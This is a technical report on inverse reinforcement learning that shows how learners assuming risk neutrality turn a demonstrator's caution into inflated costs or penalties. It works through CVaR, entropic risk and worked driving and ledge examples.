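# How Risk-Neutral Inverse Reinforcement Learning Mistakes Caution for Altered Costs

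## Learning costs from behaviour, and the assumption of risk neutrality

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. The algorithm, or learner, takes recordings of a demonstrator's behaviour, such as a driver's steering and braking, and returns a cost function, which assigns each situation and action a number that the demonstrator appears to want to keep low. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the objective and the algorithm searches for behaviour that serves it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Most of the literature uses rewards, which are costs with the sign flipped, but this report uses costs because its subject is largely accidents.

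In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and used the method to infer the cost to those drivers, in seconds, of each kind of turn and road.

Inferring costs from behaviour requires an assumption about how costs lead to actions. Where outcomes are uncertain, nearly all IRL methods assume that the demonstrator is risk-neutral, meaning that they rank uncertain costs only by expected value. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, call this the prevalent assumption in the field and observe that people are often far from risk-neutral.

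### The decision process and the behaviour model

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a cost c(s, a). For a driver following a lorry, the state might include the positions and speeds of both vehicles. The action is how hard to brake or accelerate, the transition probabilities include the chance that the lorry brakes suddenly, and the cost covers lost time, discomfort and collisions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the driver got there.

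A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Because transitions are random, a policy does not fix the total cost. It fixes a probability distribution over total costs:

Z = c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + …

Here γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later costs. In the usual formulation, set out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), the learner has a set of demonstrated trajectories and knows everything in the process except the cost function. It must find the cost function that best explains the trajectories.

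Deciding which cost function "best explains" behaviour requires a behaviour model, which maps cost functions to policies. IRL inverts this map. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists the behaviour models in common use, and the argument here relies mostly on two of them.

The simpler model is exact optimality, in which the demonstrator follows a policy that minimises the expected cost E[Z]. This model is risk-neutral because it ranks policies only by their expected cost, so two policies with the same average cost are equally good, even if one never leads to a crash and the other occasionally does.

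Exact optimality has a practical defect. A single slip by the demonstrator contradicts it, and people slip. Hence the Boltzmann model, which Ramachandran and Amir used in Bayesian IRL, where the learner returns a probability distribution over reward functions and not a single one. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The demonstrator chooses a with probability

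P(a | s) ∝ exp(−β Q(s, a)).

An action's probability falls exponentially with its expected cost, at a rate set by the parameter β. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows its choices approach the optimal ones.

This version is also risk-neutral, which is easy to miss because its formula is about probabilities. Those probabilities describe the demonstrator's own inconsistency, while the randomness of the world is averaged into Q before the exponential is applied. Suppose one action costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and another always costs exactly 1. Both have Q = 1, so the Boltzmann demonstrator takes each half the time, whatever the value of β. If the sure cost rises to 2, with β = 1, the demonstrator takes the safe action only about 27% of the time. Under this model with these costs, reliably accepting a sure cost of 2 to avoid the gamble counts as a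 consistent mistake.

The closely related maximum causal entropy model also assumes risk neutrality. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe its demonstrator as maximising expected return plus a bonus for randomising between actions. The recursion that computes its policy takes a soft maximum over the demonstrator's actions but a plain expectation over next states, so chance transitions affect the policy only through the mean value of the next state.

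### Why learn a cost at all

A learner could copy the demonstrator's policy without inferring a cost, for example by braking as hard as the demonstrator did in each state. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, point out that even a slight change in the environment, such as a different noise level in the transitions, can make a copied policy unusable, while the reward function still applies. A planner can combine the learned cost with the new transition probabilities to compute new behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

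This is why the accuracy of the cost matters. Skalse and Abate separate two uses of IRL. Someone who only wants to imitate can tolerate a wrong cost function, provided that it yields the right behaviour. Someone who wants to know the demonstrator's preferences cannot. Transfer sits much nearer to the latter use, because a cost that reproduces behaviour in the old environment may produce something quite different in a new one. (There is a separate difficulty even when the behaviour model is correct, which is that several cost functions can explain the same behaviour equally well; a cost of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.)

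A new noise level, the textbook example of a harmless change, may not be harmless when the demonstrator is cautious. Noise on the road affects how much a cautious driver slows down, and not only by changing the average cost.

### Measuring risk

A risk measure is a rule ρ that turns an uncertain cost Z into a single number ρ(Z), and the demonstrator prefers the option with the lower ρ. Expected value is one of many risk measures, and a cautious demonstrator uses a different one. The gamble above, a cost of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, has an expected value of 1 and is enough to show how the main risk measures differ.

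Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of outcomes consists of the entire 10% chance of a cost of 10 and another 10% chance of no cost, so CVaR is (0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.2 = 5. At α = 1, CVaR covers all outcomes and equals the mean. At α = 0.1 or below, it covers only the bad outcome and equals 10.

Singh and colleagues define CVaR for continuous distributions as the expected cost given that the cost is at or above its (1 − α)-quantile. This definition gives the wrong answer for the gamble, whose costs are discrete, because the 0.8-quantile is 0 and every outcome is at or above 0, so the result is 1 instead of 5. For discrete costs, one has to split the probability of the outcome that straddles the boundary, as in the calculation above. The minimum over v of v + E[max(Z − v, 0)] / α gives CVaR for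 both continuous and discrete costs. For the gamble, this minimum is 5, reached at v = 0.

Entropic risk with parameter θ is (2/θ) log E[exp(θZ/2)]. The exponential gives large costs disproportionate weight, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of cost. For small θ, the value is roughly the mean plus θ/4 times the variance. The gamble's entropic risk is about 1.59 at θ = 0.2. At θ ≈ 0.88 it reaches 5, which is also the gamble's CVaR at α = 0.2.

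CVaR and entropic risk no longer agree when the stakes are scaled up. If the stakes are multiplied by ten, so that the bad outcome costs 100, CVaR also rises tenfold, to 50, but entropic risk at the same θ rises to about 95, close to the worst case. Singh and colleagues make this criticism more generally, arguing that under entropic risk, very little aversion over moderate costs implies unrealistically strong aversion over large ones.

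A negative θ describes a demonstrator who likes risk, and one well-known IRL model unintentionally includes such a demonstrator. Ziebart and colleagues gave each whole path a probability that rises exponentially with its reward, then extended the idea to random transitions by assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. In the extended version, an action's weight is the average of exp(−cost) over its outcomes, so costs are exponentiated before they are averaged. For a single choice with no later decisions, this is entropic risk with θ = −2. The gamble is then equivalent to a certain cost of about 0.105, roughly a tenth of its mean. Gleave and Toyer warn against using this form where transitions are truly random, because it implies risk-seeking behaviour. The problem hardly affected the taxi driver study, because Ziebart and colleagues modelled the Pittsburgh road network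 as deterministic.

### Coherent risk measures and the risk envelope

CVaR belongs to a class that has a particularly useful structure. A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if Z never costs more than Z′, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: adding a sure cost a adds exactly a, so ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for λ ≥ 0.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), so pooling two risks never makes them worse.

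Entropic risk fails positive homogeneity, as the tenfold gamble showed, and so is not coherent.

The representation theorem for coherent risk measures, which Singh and colleagues take from earlier work in mathematical finance, holds that on a finite set of outcomes ρ is coherent if and only if there is a closed, convex set 𝒫 of probability distributions such that

ρ(Z) = max over q in 𝒫 of E_q[Z].

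The set 𝒫 is the risk envelope. A demonstrator with a coherent risk measure behaves as if computing expected costs under the least favourable distribution in 𝒫. The demonstrator is risk-neutral if 𝒫 contains only the true distribution p, and considers only the worst possible outcome if 𝒫 contains every distribution.

For CVaR, the envelope contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than 1/α times its true probability. At α = 0.2 the multiplier is 5, so the demonstrator may treat the 0.1 chance of paying 10 as a chance of at most 0.5, which gives an expected cost of 0.5 × 10 = 5, as before. We can therefore describe the same caution either as averaging over bad outcomes or as inflating their probability and then acting risk-neutrally, and we can't tell which from a single choice.

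The envelope also covers people who do not know the odds. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people choose the known urn whether they are offered $10 for drawing red or $10 for drawing black. No single belief about the unknown urn explains a strict preference for the known urn in both bets, but an envelope does, because the person judges each bet by the mixture that is worst for it.

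### Risk at each step, or risk of the total

Unlike the one-step gamble, driving involves several steps. A risk measure can then be applied in two ways, which can give very different results.

A demonstrator can apply ρ once, to the total cost Z. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, define their demonstrator's risk in this way, on the cumulative cost over a planning horizon. Or the demonstrator can work backwards from the end, replacing the uncertain future at each step with its risk-measured value:

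ρ(c₀ + ρ(c₁ + ρ(c₂ + …))).

This is nested risk, where each inner ρ uses the information available at that step.

Suppose the lorry brakes with probability 0.2, and braking leads to a collision costing 10 with probability 0.5. The total cost is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, the same gamble as before, so its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 5. Nested CVaR instead evaluates the risk one stage at a time, starting with the last. Once the lorry has braked, the worst fifth of outcomes are all collisions, so the CVaR is 10. Before it brakes, the driver faces a value of 10 with probability 0.2, so the CVaR is again 10. This is twice the CVaR of the total cost, though the only difference is that the driver learns the outcome in two stages. Expected value gives 1 either way. Entropic risk without discounting also gives the same answer both ways, because expectations of the exponentiated cost combine across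 stages as ordinary averages do.

The two versions also differ in whether costs already incurred can affect the demonstrator's choices. Under nested risk they cannot, because they are a sure amount and translation invariance removes them from every comparison. Under risk of the total, they can matter a great deal. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model the demonstrator as maximising the expected value of a utility function applied once to the total reward, with a concave function representing risk aversion. In their example, people choose between a sure €50 and a gamble on €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they arrive with €1,000 already earned, and to take the sure money if they arrive with nothing. The state is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the state cannot describe this behaviour.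 Lazzati and Metelli also prove that the utility function makes no difference when transitions are deterministic, since there is then no risk.

### Where the caution goes

Skalse and Abate describe the learner's problem using two maps from costs to behaviour: g, which the demonstrator follows, and f, which the learner assumes. Let c* be the demonstrator's cost function. With unlimited data, the learner infers a cost function ĉ for which f(ĉ) = g(c*). If f and g differ, the learner's model is misspecified, and ĉ need not resemble c*.

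Suppose the demonstrator in g is risk-averse and the one in f is risk-neutral. A driver who values the gamble at its CVaR of 5 will accept a sure cost of 3 to avoid it. Given the driver's true costs, the learner would value the gamble at 1, so the driver's choice would look like a mistake. The learner has no parameter for risk attitude. If it keeps the true costs, the best it can do is lower β to 0, which treats a consistent driver as a random one. If it can change the costs, it can raise the cost of the avoided accident enough to explain the choice, and Lazzati and Metelli note that in standard IRL the reward function does indirectly capture the risk attitude. There may also be no cost ĉ that satisfies the equation, in which case the learner fits the behaviour badly. The questions are therefore how a model with no risk parameter accounts for caution, and what happens when someone uses the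 resulting cost function on a different road.

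## How caution becomes an inflated cost

A learner with no risk parameter can often reproduce a cautious demonstrator's behavior perfectly by adding an extra cost to each action. This extra cost is the amount that risk aversion adds to the cost the demonstrator assigns to what may happen next. When the demonstrator uses nested risk, a short formula gives that amount.

### The identity

Let V(s) be the lowest risk-measured cost that the demonstrator can secure from state s onwards. Under nested risk, V satisfies

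V(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + γ ρ(V(s′))],

where s′ is the random next state after action a. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, give the same equation for rewards. Write Q_ρ(s, a) for the expression in square brackets, which is the demonstrator's valuation of action a in state s.

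A risk-neutral planner with some other cost function ĉ solves a Bellman equation that has an expectation in place of the risk measure:

W(s) = min over a of [ĉ(s, a) + γ E[W(s′)]].

Now choose

ĉ(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ (ρ(V(s′)) − E[V(s′)]).

The claim is that the demonstrator's policy is optimal for a risk-neutral planner with this cost. To check it, put V in place of W on the right-hand side of the planner's equation. The expectations cancel:

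ĉ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] = c(s, a) + γ ρ(V(s′)) = Q_ρ(s, a).

The demonstrator's equation makes V(s) the smallest of these values over all actions, so V also solves the planner's equation. The planner's equation has only one solution when γ is below 1 and costs are bounded, because applying its right-hand side to two candidate solutions reduces the largest gap between them to at most γ times its original size. Therefore W = V, and the same actions are optimal for the demonstrator and the planner.

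The cancellation holds for every action, including the bad ones, so the planner also agrees with the demonstrator about how much worse each alternative is. A Boltzmann demonstrator with costs c and risk measure ρ therefore makes the same mistakes, at the same rates, as a risk-neutral Boltzmann demonstrator with costs ĉ, whatever the value of β. The learner's equation f(ĉ) = g(c*) has an exact solution here, and no quantity of data from this environment can reveal that the behaviour model is wrong. (The substitution also works for the maximum causal entropy model, with a soft minimum in both Bellman equations.)

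This derivation comes straight from the two Bellman equations and not from a paper, but ĉ is a special case of a published theorem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied risk-neutral agents who receive a bonus for randomising, with weight λ. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state. Cao and colleagues proved that exactly one reward function makes π optimal with v as its value function:

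r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s).

If π is the cautious demonstrator's policy, λ is 1/β and v is −V, with V computed using the soft minimum, then r is exactly −ĉ. Because v is arbitrary, ĉ is one member of a large family of costs that fit equally well. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the family and picks one member by a least-squares rule. Such a rule determines which cost to report, but the demonstrator may have had a different one. Within the family, ĉ is the cost that leaves the demonstrator's V unchanged.

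*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) first fits a function Q to the demonstrations and then recovers the reward as Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]. This is correct for a risk-neutral demonstrator, whose Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. A cautious demonstrator's Q contains γ ρ(V(s′)) instead of γ E[V(s′)], so the subtraction leaves the difference between the two in the recovered immediate reward.

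*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) uses convex risk measures, a wider class than coherent ones, and applies the measure to the discounted future value. By the same argument, the added term is then ρ(γV(s′)) − γ E[V(s′)]. Discounting before applying ρ makes no difference for coherent measures, because γ can be factored out of ρ, but it does for entropic risk.

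*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) reports that rewards depending only on the current state and action cannot express most risk-sensitive tasks. The identity is compatible with this result because it is a weaker claim. Its added term uses V, the value of continuing optimally, so ĉ reproduces the demonstrator's optimal policy and the value of departing from it for one step. A risk-neutral planner using ĉ may still rank two arbitrary, mediocre policies differently from the demonstrator.

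### Where the extra cost falls

The added term is γ times the risk premium on the next state's value. If that value is certain, ρ(V(s′)) equals E[V(s′)] and the term is zero. The value can be certain even when the next state is not, so a driver who may end up in either of two equally good lanes faces no premium.

If a coherent risk measure's envelope contains the true distribution, the term can't be negative, because the worst expected cost over a set that includes the truth is at least the true expected cost. The altered cost ĉ is therefore never below the demonstrator's own cost c. It exceeds c most beside hazards, where one step can lead to states of very different value. The two costs nearly coincide on an empty motorway but may differ greatly a metre from a cliff, even before anything bad has happened.

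The lorry example from the discussion of nested risk shows how far ahead of an accident the premium can appear. Without discounting, the driver's nested CVaR is 10 both before and after the lorry brakes. Once it has braked, a collision costing 10 has probability 0.5, so the expected cost is 5 and the premium is 5. Before it brakes, the next state has a value of 10 with probability 0.2, so the expected value is 2 and the premium is 8.

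A risk-neutral planner with cost ĉ therefore incurs a cost of 8 for following the lorry, another 5 if it brakes, and another 10 if there is a collision. The expected total is 8 + 0.2 × (5 + 0.5 × 10) = 10, which matches the driver's nested CVaR. The planner incurs 8 of that 10 on every trip, including the four in five on which the lorry never brakes. The driver doesn't mind following lorries and is averse only to the spread of possible outcomes, but someone reading ĉ as a list of preferences would conclude that the driver hates following them.

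### The ledge example

A walker can take a short route along a ledge or a safe detour. The short route costs 4 in time and effort and carries a 0.02 chance of an accident that costs 100. The detour always costs 10.

The expected cost of the short route is 4 + 0.02 × 100 = 6, so a risk-neutral walker takes it. Suppose the demonstrator instead uses CVaR at α = 0.1. The worst tenth of outcomes includes the 2% with an accident and another 8% without one, so its average cost is 4 + (0.02 / 0.1) × 100 = 24. This is more than the detour's 10, so the demonstrator takes the detour. The risk premium on the short route is 24 − 6 = 18.

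Another risk measure can give the same result as CVaR. A walker with entropic risk at θ ≈ 0.084 values the accident risk at (2/θ) log(0.98 + 0.02 exp(100θ/2)), or about 20. This walker also puts the short route at 24 and would produce the same demonstrations.

Suppose a risk-neutral learner sees the demonstrations and knows the two step costs and the accident probability. If it keeps the accident cost at 100, its best fit is β = 0, which gives 1,000 detours in a row a likelihood of one half to the power of 1,000. Any learner that is free to change a cost will do so, because the change can raise the likelihood almost to 1.

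The learner can make the change by treating the accident cost x as unknown, or by keeping x at 100 and adding a cost y for walking by the ledge. How much it can infer about x or y depends on how the demonstrator behaves.

If the demonstrator always detours, the data give only lower bounds on the costs. With no ledge charge, the detour is optimal when 4 + 0.02x ≥ 10, so the accident must cost at least 300. With the accident cost fixed at 100, the detour is optimal when 6 + y ≥ 10, so the charge must be at least 4. An accident cost of 300 fits the data as well as one of 3 million. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general point that a deterministic policy identifies the best action in each state but not how much better it is than the others.

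A Boltzmann demonstrator does convey the size of the difference. With β = 1, the odds of taking the detour are exp(24 − 10) to 1, or about 1.2 million to 1. The learner must reproduce these odds, so it must also value the short route at 24:

- With the accident cost as the unknown, 4 + 0.02x = 24, so x = 1000. This is the true cost divided by α.
- With the ledge charge as the unknown, 6 + y = 24, so y = 18. This is the risk premium, exactly as the identity prescribes.

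At these odds, a researcher would have to watch more than a million walks to see one along the ledge, so exact cost estimates are mostly theoretical. After 1,000 detours and no ledge walks, an accident cost of 1000 has a likelihood above 0.999 and a cost of 800 about 0.96, so the data hardly favour one over the other. The estimate becomes practical when the demonstrator is less consistent. With β = 0.1, the walker takes the ledge about 20% of the time, and a learner that knows β still arrives at 1000 or 18.

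### Two altered costs that fit the same data

An accident cost of 1000 and a ledge charge of 18 are very different accounts of the walker. Under one, the walker regards an accident as ten times as bad as it is. Under the other, the walker judges accidents correctly but dislikes ledges, and would pay 18 to avoid standing near one even if a fence made falling impossible. Neither is true, and both fit the demonstrations perfectly. So does every mixture that satisfies

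0.02x + y = 20,

such as an accident cost of 550 with a ledge charge of 9.

The theorem by Cao and colleagues explains the tie. Adding φ(s) − γ E[φ(s′)] to the learner's costs gives another perfect fit for any function φ of the state. Under the proximity charge, the short route costs 22 per walk and an accident costs 100. If φ is 900 in the accident state and 0 elsewhere, and there is no discounting, the accident cost rises to 1000 and the cost of the short route falls by 0.02 × 900 = 18, back to 4. This turns the proximity charge into the inflated accident cost without changing the value of either route. The tie depends on the ledge's present accident probability of 0.02, so the two costs can lead to different route choices at a ledge with another probability.

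If both x and y are free, the demonstrations alone cannot determine their values, so the learner needs another criterion. In practice this is often a penalty on large parameters; Garg and colleagues, for instance, offer a squared penalty on rewards as one option. Suppose the learner starts from the true values, 100 and 0, and picks the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared changes. It ends with an accident cost of about 100.4 and a ledge charge of about 17.99, so it attributes nearly all of the walker's caution to the proximity charge. If the programmer instead measures the accident cost in units of 100, a routine choice of scaling, the same rule gives an accident cost of 820 and a charge of 3.6, and the walker appears to fear accidents rather than ledges only because the units changed.

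### When costs attach only to states

The identity requires a cost for each state and action, because the premium depends on what the action might lead to. Many IRL methods allow only a cost for each state. In the ledge example, this restriction does not worsen the fit, because the learner can add the extra cost to the ledge state or raise the cost of the accident state.

The restriction begins to matter when one state offers actions with different risks. On the ledge, for example, the walker might choose between a careful, an ordinary and a hurried step, with accident probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the accident cost is 50, 100 and 100 for these steps. The last two values are equal because an accident probability of 0.1 already fills the worst tenth of outcomes. The premiums over expected cost are 45, 90 and 80, and a learner that can assign costs to actions can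 add exactly those amounts.

A learner with state costs can adjust only three numbers: the cost of being on the ledge, the cost of the accident and the cost of reaching the far side. Whatever their values, the expected cost of a step is a linear function of the accident probability. No linear function equals 50 at 0.05, 100 at 0.1 and 100 at 0.2, so the learner must get the cost of at least one kind of step wrong. A cost for being on the ledge also applies equally to all three kinds of step, so it discourages the careful step as much as the hurried one, even though the careful step removes most of the danger.

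The problem is general. As Cao and colleagues note, a policy with n states and k actions contains n(k − 1) independent numbers. A state-only cost has n numbers, but only n − 1 of them affect the policy, because adding a constant to every state's cost changes no choice. So even with two actions, a state-only cost has too few numbers to match every policy. A risk-neutral model can always match a risk-neutral demonstrator whose true costs depend only on the state, but it generally can't match a cautious demonstrator with the same costs unless its own costs depend on more than the state.

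Real learners are often more restricted and can only adjust one weight for each of a few hand-written features. Singh and colleagues fitted costs of this kind to people driving a simulated car behind an erratic lead car, once with a coherent risk measure and once assuming risk neutrality. One of the six features penalised closeness, but only when the gap was below 2.5 metres, roughly the distance at which the cars collide. For one cautious driver, the weight on this feature was 0.075 in the risk-sensitive fit and 0.188 in the risk-neutral fit, while the weight on falling too far behind dropped from 0.635 to 0.231. We would expect this pattern if the risk-neutral fit had mistaken the driver's caution for a higher cost of being close.

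For another driver, described as highly risk-averse, who kept about six car lengths back, the closeness weight instead fell from 0.092 in the risk-sensitive fit to 0.047 in the risk-neutral one. This suggests that risk-neutral learners don't always inflate the cost of accidents, which is consistent with the identity. It guarantees inflation only when the learner can add the premium wherever it arises, and none of the six features measured the spread of the next state's value. The weights in each fit also had to sum to one, so they show relative importance, not absolute cost. The risk-sensitive weights are themselves estimates, so comparing the two fits doesn't show how close either is to the driver's true costs.

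### Caution as pessimistic probability

A third explanation of the walker's behaviour leaves every cost unchanged. At α = 0.1, the least favourable distribution in the CVaR envelope raises the chance of an accident tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.2, so the expected cost of the short route becomes 4 + 0.2 × 100 = 24. The cautious walker therefore acts the same way as a risk-neutral walker who believes an accident is ten times as likely as it is.

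This also explains why the inflated accident cost is 100/α. An accident adds its probability times its cost to the expected cost, and 0.2 × 100 equals 0.02 × 1000. The learner keeps the probability fixed at 0.02, so it infers a cost ten times as high.

| Account of the walker | Step cost of short route | Accident probability | Accident cost | Value of short route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs, risk-neutral | 4 | 0.02 | 100 | 6 |
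| Inflated accident cost | 4 | 0.02 | 1000 | 24 |
| Proximity charge | 22 | 0.02 | 100 | 24 |
| Pessimistic probability | 4 | 0.2 | 100 | 24 |

The same holds over many steps. Rigter and colleagues describe nested coherent risk as the expected value in a decision process whose transition probabilities an adversary alters at each step, within the envelope. Let q(s′ | s, a) be the distribution that the adversary chooses when the future is worth V. Then ρ(V(s′)) is the expectation of V under q, and the added term in ĉ becomes

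γ × the sum over s′ of (q(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a)) V(s′).

Each term in this sum is the distortion in a state's probability multiplied by that state's value. Conventional IRL does not represent q. The learner is either given T or estimates it by counting transitions, so it uses the real frequencies regardless of the probabilities the demonstrator acts on. With T fixed, the learner can account for the difference between q and T only by changing the cost function.

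Researchers in robust control have worked out this exchange between probabilities and costs in detail. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, consider a planner who guards against errors in the transition probabilities, up to a fixed size. They prove that the planner's Bellman equation is the ordinary one with a penalty subtracted from the reward, and that the part of the penalty due to the transitions equals γ times the permitted error times a measure of how much the value function varies between states. If one measures the error by summing absolute changes in probability, the relevant measure of variation is half the range of the value function. On the ledge, the pessimistic walker moves 0.18 of probability from safety to the accident, a total change of 0.36, and half the range is 50. The penalty is 0.36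 × 50 = 18, the same as the risk premium. (Strictly, the theorem asks for an error small enough that every altered distribution is valid, and a shift of 0.18 in the safe direction would make the accident probability negative. The worst case lies in the other direction, so the number stands.)

The correspondence is incomplete. An error of fixed size adds a penalty even where the next state is certain, unless the modeller rules out impossible transitions, which Kumar and colleagues also show how to do. CVaR multiplies probabilities, so an event with probability zero stays at zero, and the premium disappears where the next state is certain.

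Designers sometimes deliberately choose between the two representations. In offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm must learn a policy from a fixed set of recordings, some methods discourage poorly understood actions by subtracting a penalty from the reward, while others, such as that of Rigter and colleagues, make the simulated transitions more pessimistic. A designer who adds a penalty knows that it stands for uncertainty and can remove it when better data arrive. A risk-neutral learner recovers ĉ from demonstrations without separating the cost from the premium.

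Risk-sensitive IRL avoids the problem by letting the probabilities vary. It assumes that people act on a set of subjectively distorted distributions instead of a single fixed one, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) summarise in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For the driver who kept six car lengths back, Singh and colleagues inferred a set of distributions in which the lead car's chance of braking ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, when the actual probability in the simulator was 0.3. They had not told participants that probability, so the driver may have been averse to risk or may have believed that the lead car braked more often than it did.

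## When no altered cost can reproduce the caution

The identity for ĉ guarantees an exact fit if the demonstrator assesses risk one step at a time and the learner can set a separate cost for every state and action. If either condition fails, there may be no cost function that reproduces the behaviour. When none exists, the learner still returns a cost function, but it fits badly and can set the cost of accidents too low as well as too high.

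### Choices that depend on past gains and losses

The first condition can fail when the demonstrator cares about the risk of the total. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, people choose between a sure €50 and a gamble for €150. People with nothing take the €50, and people with €1,000 gamble. Suppose the gamble pays out half the time and everyone maximises the expected value of log(10 + total), a concave utility function. Someone with nothing then values the gamble at a sure €30, because log(40) is the average of log(10) and log(160). Someone with €1,000 values it at about €72. €50 lies between these two values, so the first person takes it and the second gambles.

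The same utility function produces the same switch when the amounts are closer together. In another version of the example, people arrive with €0 or €100 and can gamble on €200 at even odds.

A risk-neutral learner that attaches costs to states and actions has one value for Q(s, gamble) and one for Q(s, sure), regardless of what each person earned before reaching s. The gamble is strictly better for the richer person only if Q(s, gamble) < Q(s, sure), while the sure €50 is strictly better for the poorer person only if the inequality is reversed. The learner can at best make the two values equal, for instance by setting every cost to zero, but then the fitted cost doesn't favor either choice in s.

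A Boltzmann learner must likewise give both people the same odds, so it fits the overall frequency of each choice. If half of the recorded people arrive with €1,000, the data contain as many gambles as sure payments, and the learner infers equal costs for the two. If nine in ten do, it infers, with β = 1, that the gamble's cost is lower by log 9, or about 2.2. Everyone has the same preferences in both datasets, and only the mix of arrivals differs. In both cases past earnings predict each choice perfectly, but the learner treats the variation in choices as random error.

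This failure can be detected in the data, unlike the one in the ledge example, where the fits were perfect. Sorting the choices in s by past earnings would show that the behaviour model is wrong.

Past losses can matter in the same way as past gains. Suppose the walker from the ledge example applies CVaR at α = 0.1 to the cost of a whole day, and that on 5% of days an earlier mishap has already cost 100. The ledge still costs 4 with a 0.02 chance of an accident costing 100, and the detour still costs 10. The walker can decide in the morning which route to take in each case:

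| Route after a mishap | Route on other days | CVaR of the day's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge | Ledge | 74 |
| Ledge | Detour | 58 |
| Detour | Detour | 60 |
| Detour | Ledge | 76 |

The best plan is to take the ledge after a mishap and the detour otherwise. After a mishap, the day is already in the worst tenth, so any further cost counts in proportion to its probability, and the walker chooses the ledge because its expected cost is 6 and the detour's is 10. On other days, an accident would move the day into the worst tenth, so the walker accepts the detour's higher expected cost to avoid one.

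This requires the walker to stick to the morning's plan. A walker who stopped at the ledge and recalculated the CVaR of the remaining cost would get 24 for the short route even after a mishap, and would take the detour. Someone who maximises the expected utility of the total cost would keep to the plan, because it is still the best one on arrival.

According to *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025), Bäuerle and Ott (for CVaR) and Bäuerle and Rieder (for expected utility) showed that optimal behaviour generally depends on the current state and the reward accumulated so far. Entropic risk without discounting is an exception. If a cost K has already occurred and Z is the remaining cost, then exp(θ(K + Z)/2) = exp(θK/2) · exp(θZ/2), so K multiplies the exponentiated cost of every option by the same factor and doesn't change how the options rank. A walker with entropic risk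 therefore takes the same route whatever happened earlier, and over a finite number of steps the added cost from the identity still reproduces the behaviour.

### What a memoryless policy loses

A policy is memoryless if it depends on the current state and time step but not on how the demonstrator got there. Lazzati and Metelli state in Proposition 3.1 that, for some decision process, the best policy achieves 0.5 more expected utility than the best memoryless one. Utility in their setting runs from 0 to the number of steps, and their example has four steps, so the gap is an eighth of the range.

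In the example, a person reaches a choice having earned either 1 or 0, with equal probability. The person can take a sure 0.5, or gamble on winning 1 with a probability of about 0.65. The utility function rises steeply from 0 at a total of 0 to 2.5 at a total of 0.5. It then barely rises, reaching 2.7 at 1.5, before climbing to 3.99 at 2. The expected utilities are:

| Already earned | Sure 0.5 | Gamble |
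|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 2.70 | 3.51 |

Someone who takes the sure payment when they have nothing and gambles when they have 1 averages 3.00. Every memoryless policy averages 2.60, including those that randomise between the two actions.

So the gap in this example is about 0.40, not 0.5. The proof defines one of its constants as the solution of an equation that has no solution, and no value of that constant brings the gap above 0.45. The claim still holds, because adding a fifth step raises the top of the utility range to 5 and allows a gap of 0.5. With four steps, smaller margins elsewhere in the construction can bring the gap arbitrarily close to 0.5.

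A more important limitation is that Lazzati and Metelli chose this utility function to produce a large gap. It describes someone who is risk-averse at low totals and risk-seeking at high ones. If the €150 gamble is evaluated with log(10 + total) instead, and half of the people arrive rich, the best memoryless policy always takes the sure €50. It loses about 0.01 in expected utility, roughly 0.2% of the range. A memoryless model can therefore get half of someone's choices wrong even though following it would barely reduce that person's expected utility.

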